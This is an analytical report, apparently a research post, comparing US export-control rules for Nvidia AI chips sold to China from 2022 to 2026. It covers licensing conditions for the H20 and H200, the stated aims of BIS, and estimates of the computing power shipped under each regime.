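| Review policy | No licence below the limits; presumption of denial above them | The same, plus 25 days' notice for a middle group | Licence for the H20 too; no published review policy for it | Licences for selected buyers | Case-by-case review |
| Buyer checks | General bans on Entity List and military buyers | The same | The same, plus licence review for the H20 | Licence review; details not public | Certificates on military use, site security and customer screening |
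| Quantity limit | None | None | None published | None published | Half of American shipments; reportedly 75,000 chips per licence |
| Payment to the US government | None | None | None | 15 percent of revenue, expected but not in any regulation | 25 percent tariff |
| Checks on use | Licence needed for large supercomputers | The same | The same | Any further terms not public | List of remote users; promises about access and model weights |

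In 2022 and 2023, BIS's controls depended much more on the chip than on the terms of the sale. If a chip such as the H20 was below the limits, Nvidia could sell any number of them to any Chinese company that wasn't on a blacklist or working for the military. The buyer could rent them out without giving BIS a list of its customers. If a chip was above the limits, BIS's default was to refuse the sale, and a buyer's good record made little difference.

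In 2026 the US government allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China but attached conditions to each sale. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. A company that could have ordered H20s freely in 2024 had to describe its security, customers and screening procedures to get H200s, and Nvidia had to show that the sales weren't leaving American buyers short of chips.

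Under the published limits, Nvidia could keep selling by designing chips to fit the rules, and it did so twice. To sell the H200, it instead needed officials to approve particular customers, which made lobbying and good relations with the administration more valuable. It also became harder for a competitor or a member of Congress to tell whether officials were treating everyone alike, because licences are confidential, while the numerical limits were public.

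BIS had been considering some of the new checks for years. In the 2023 rule, it asked cloud companies and others to comment on possible know-your-customer requirements, because Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres abroad. The January 2026 rule instead made such requirements a condition for sending chips to China itself.

### What stayed the same

The US government barred sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China throughout. In 2022 these were the A100 and H100, and by 2026 they were Blackwell and Rubin. Because Nvidia kept improving its products, the government could allow the sale of a chip far above the old limits while still withholding several better ones.

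Sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China also remained restricted. BIS had introduced a licence requirement for these sales in 2023, after reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for them, so ByteDance had a reasonable chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing but not in Malaysia. This is odd if the main worry is the Chinese military, which would find it easier to access a data centre in Beijing. It makes more sense if the aim was to keep Chinese companies from getting Blackwell chips abroad.

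Nvidia could also still sell weaker products without a licence, as it had under the earlier restrictions. The RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies reportedly ordered in 2026 comply with the export rules, much as the H20 once did. The H200 conditions covered only the most powerful chips Nvidia sold to China.

### A loosening or a tighter form of control?

Most close observers of the policy described it as a loosening. Covington called it an "easing" and a "more favorable" review policy, because exporters who had faced almost certain refusal could now have their applications considered on their merits. Chris McGuire, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren also saw it as a loosening, but they focused on how much computing power China would gain.

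The government's stated aim was much more modest in 2026 than in 2022. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said that the United States should no longer settle for a relative advantage in chips, and should "maintain as large of a lead as possible". In January 2026 the bureau said its conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed America's. A policy that let China catch up most of the way could meet this later aim, but not the 2022 one.

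BIS's stated reasons also narrowed. In 2022 it cited surveillance and human rights as well as military risks, and it included human rights in its grounds for refusing licences. The January 2026 rule doesn't mention human rights. It excludes the national police because the regulations count them as military end users. A private company that builds surveillance systems could presumably still apply unless BIS had put it on the Entity List.

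Kessler, Lutnick and Nvidia emphasised the conditions on the sales, arguing that the government could allow the chip and still manage the risk. None of them is reported to have said that the policy as a whole was stricter than before.

When Nvidia sold H800s and H20s without licences, BIS received no applications identifying the buyers, the quantities they wanted or the people who would use the chips over the internet. It had all of this information for the H200, at least on paper. The 2026 conditions also made it much harder for Nvidia to sell a powerful chip designed only for China, which is how it had got around the 2022 limits within months.

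The January 2026 rule loosened the previous policy, a presumption of denial, by adding conditions under which BIS could allow sales it would otherwise have refused. The terms were tighter only in comparison with earlier years, when Nvidia could sell chips without a license, and unlicensed sales of the H20 had ended in April 2025. The controls were also weaker than the list of conditions suggests, because BIS relied heavily on what buyers told Nvidia.

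The computing power sent to China is harder to compare, but the smaller sales of 2026 probably delivered more of it for training. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in about ten weeks in early 2025, and only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in its best quarter under the 2026 terms. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, which have the same total TPP as about 594,000 H20s. Buyers could have got that many H20s for $4.6 billion only if they paid less than $7,800 each, and they almost certainly paid more. This comparison assumes that Nvidia wasn't charging far more than $27,000 for an H200 by the autumn.

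For running finished models, the result is the opposite. The same 89,000 H200s have only as much memory bandwidth as about 107,000 H20s. The H20 sales would have provided more total bandwidth unless each H20 cost over $43,000, well above the price of an H200.
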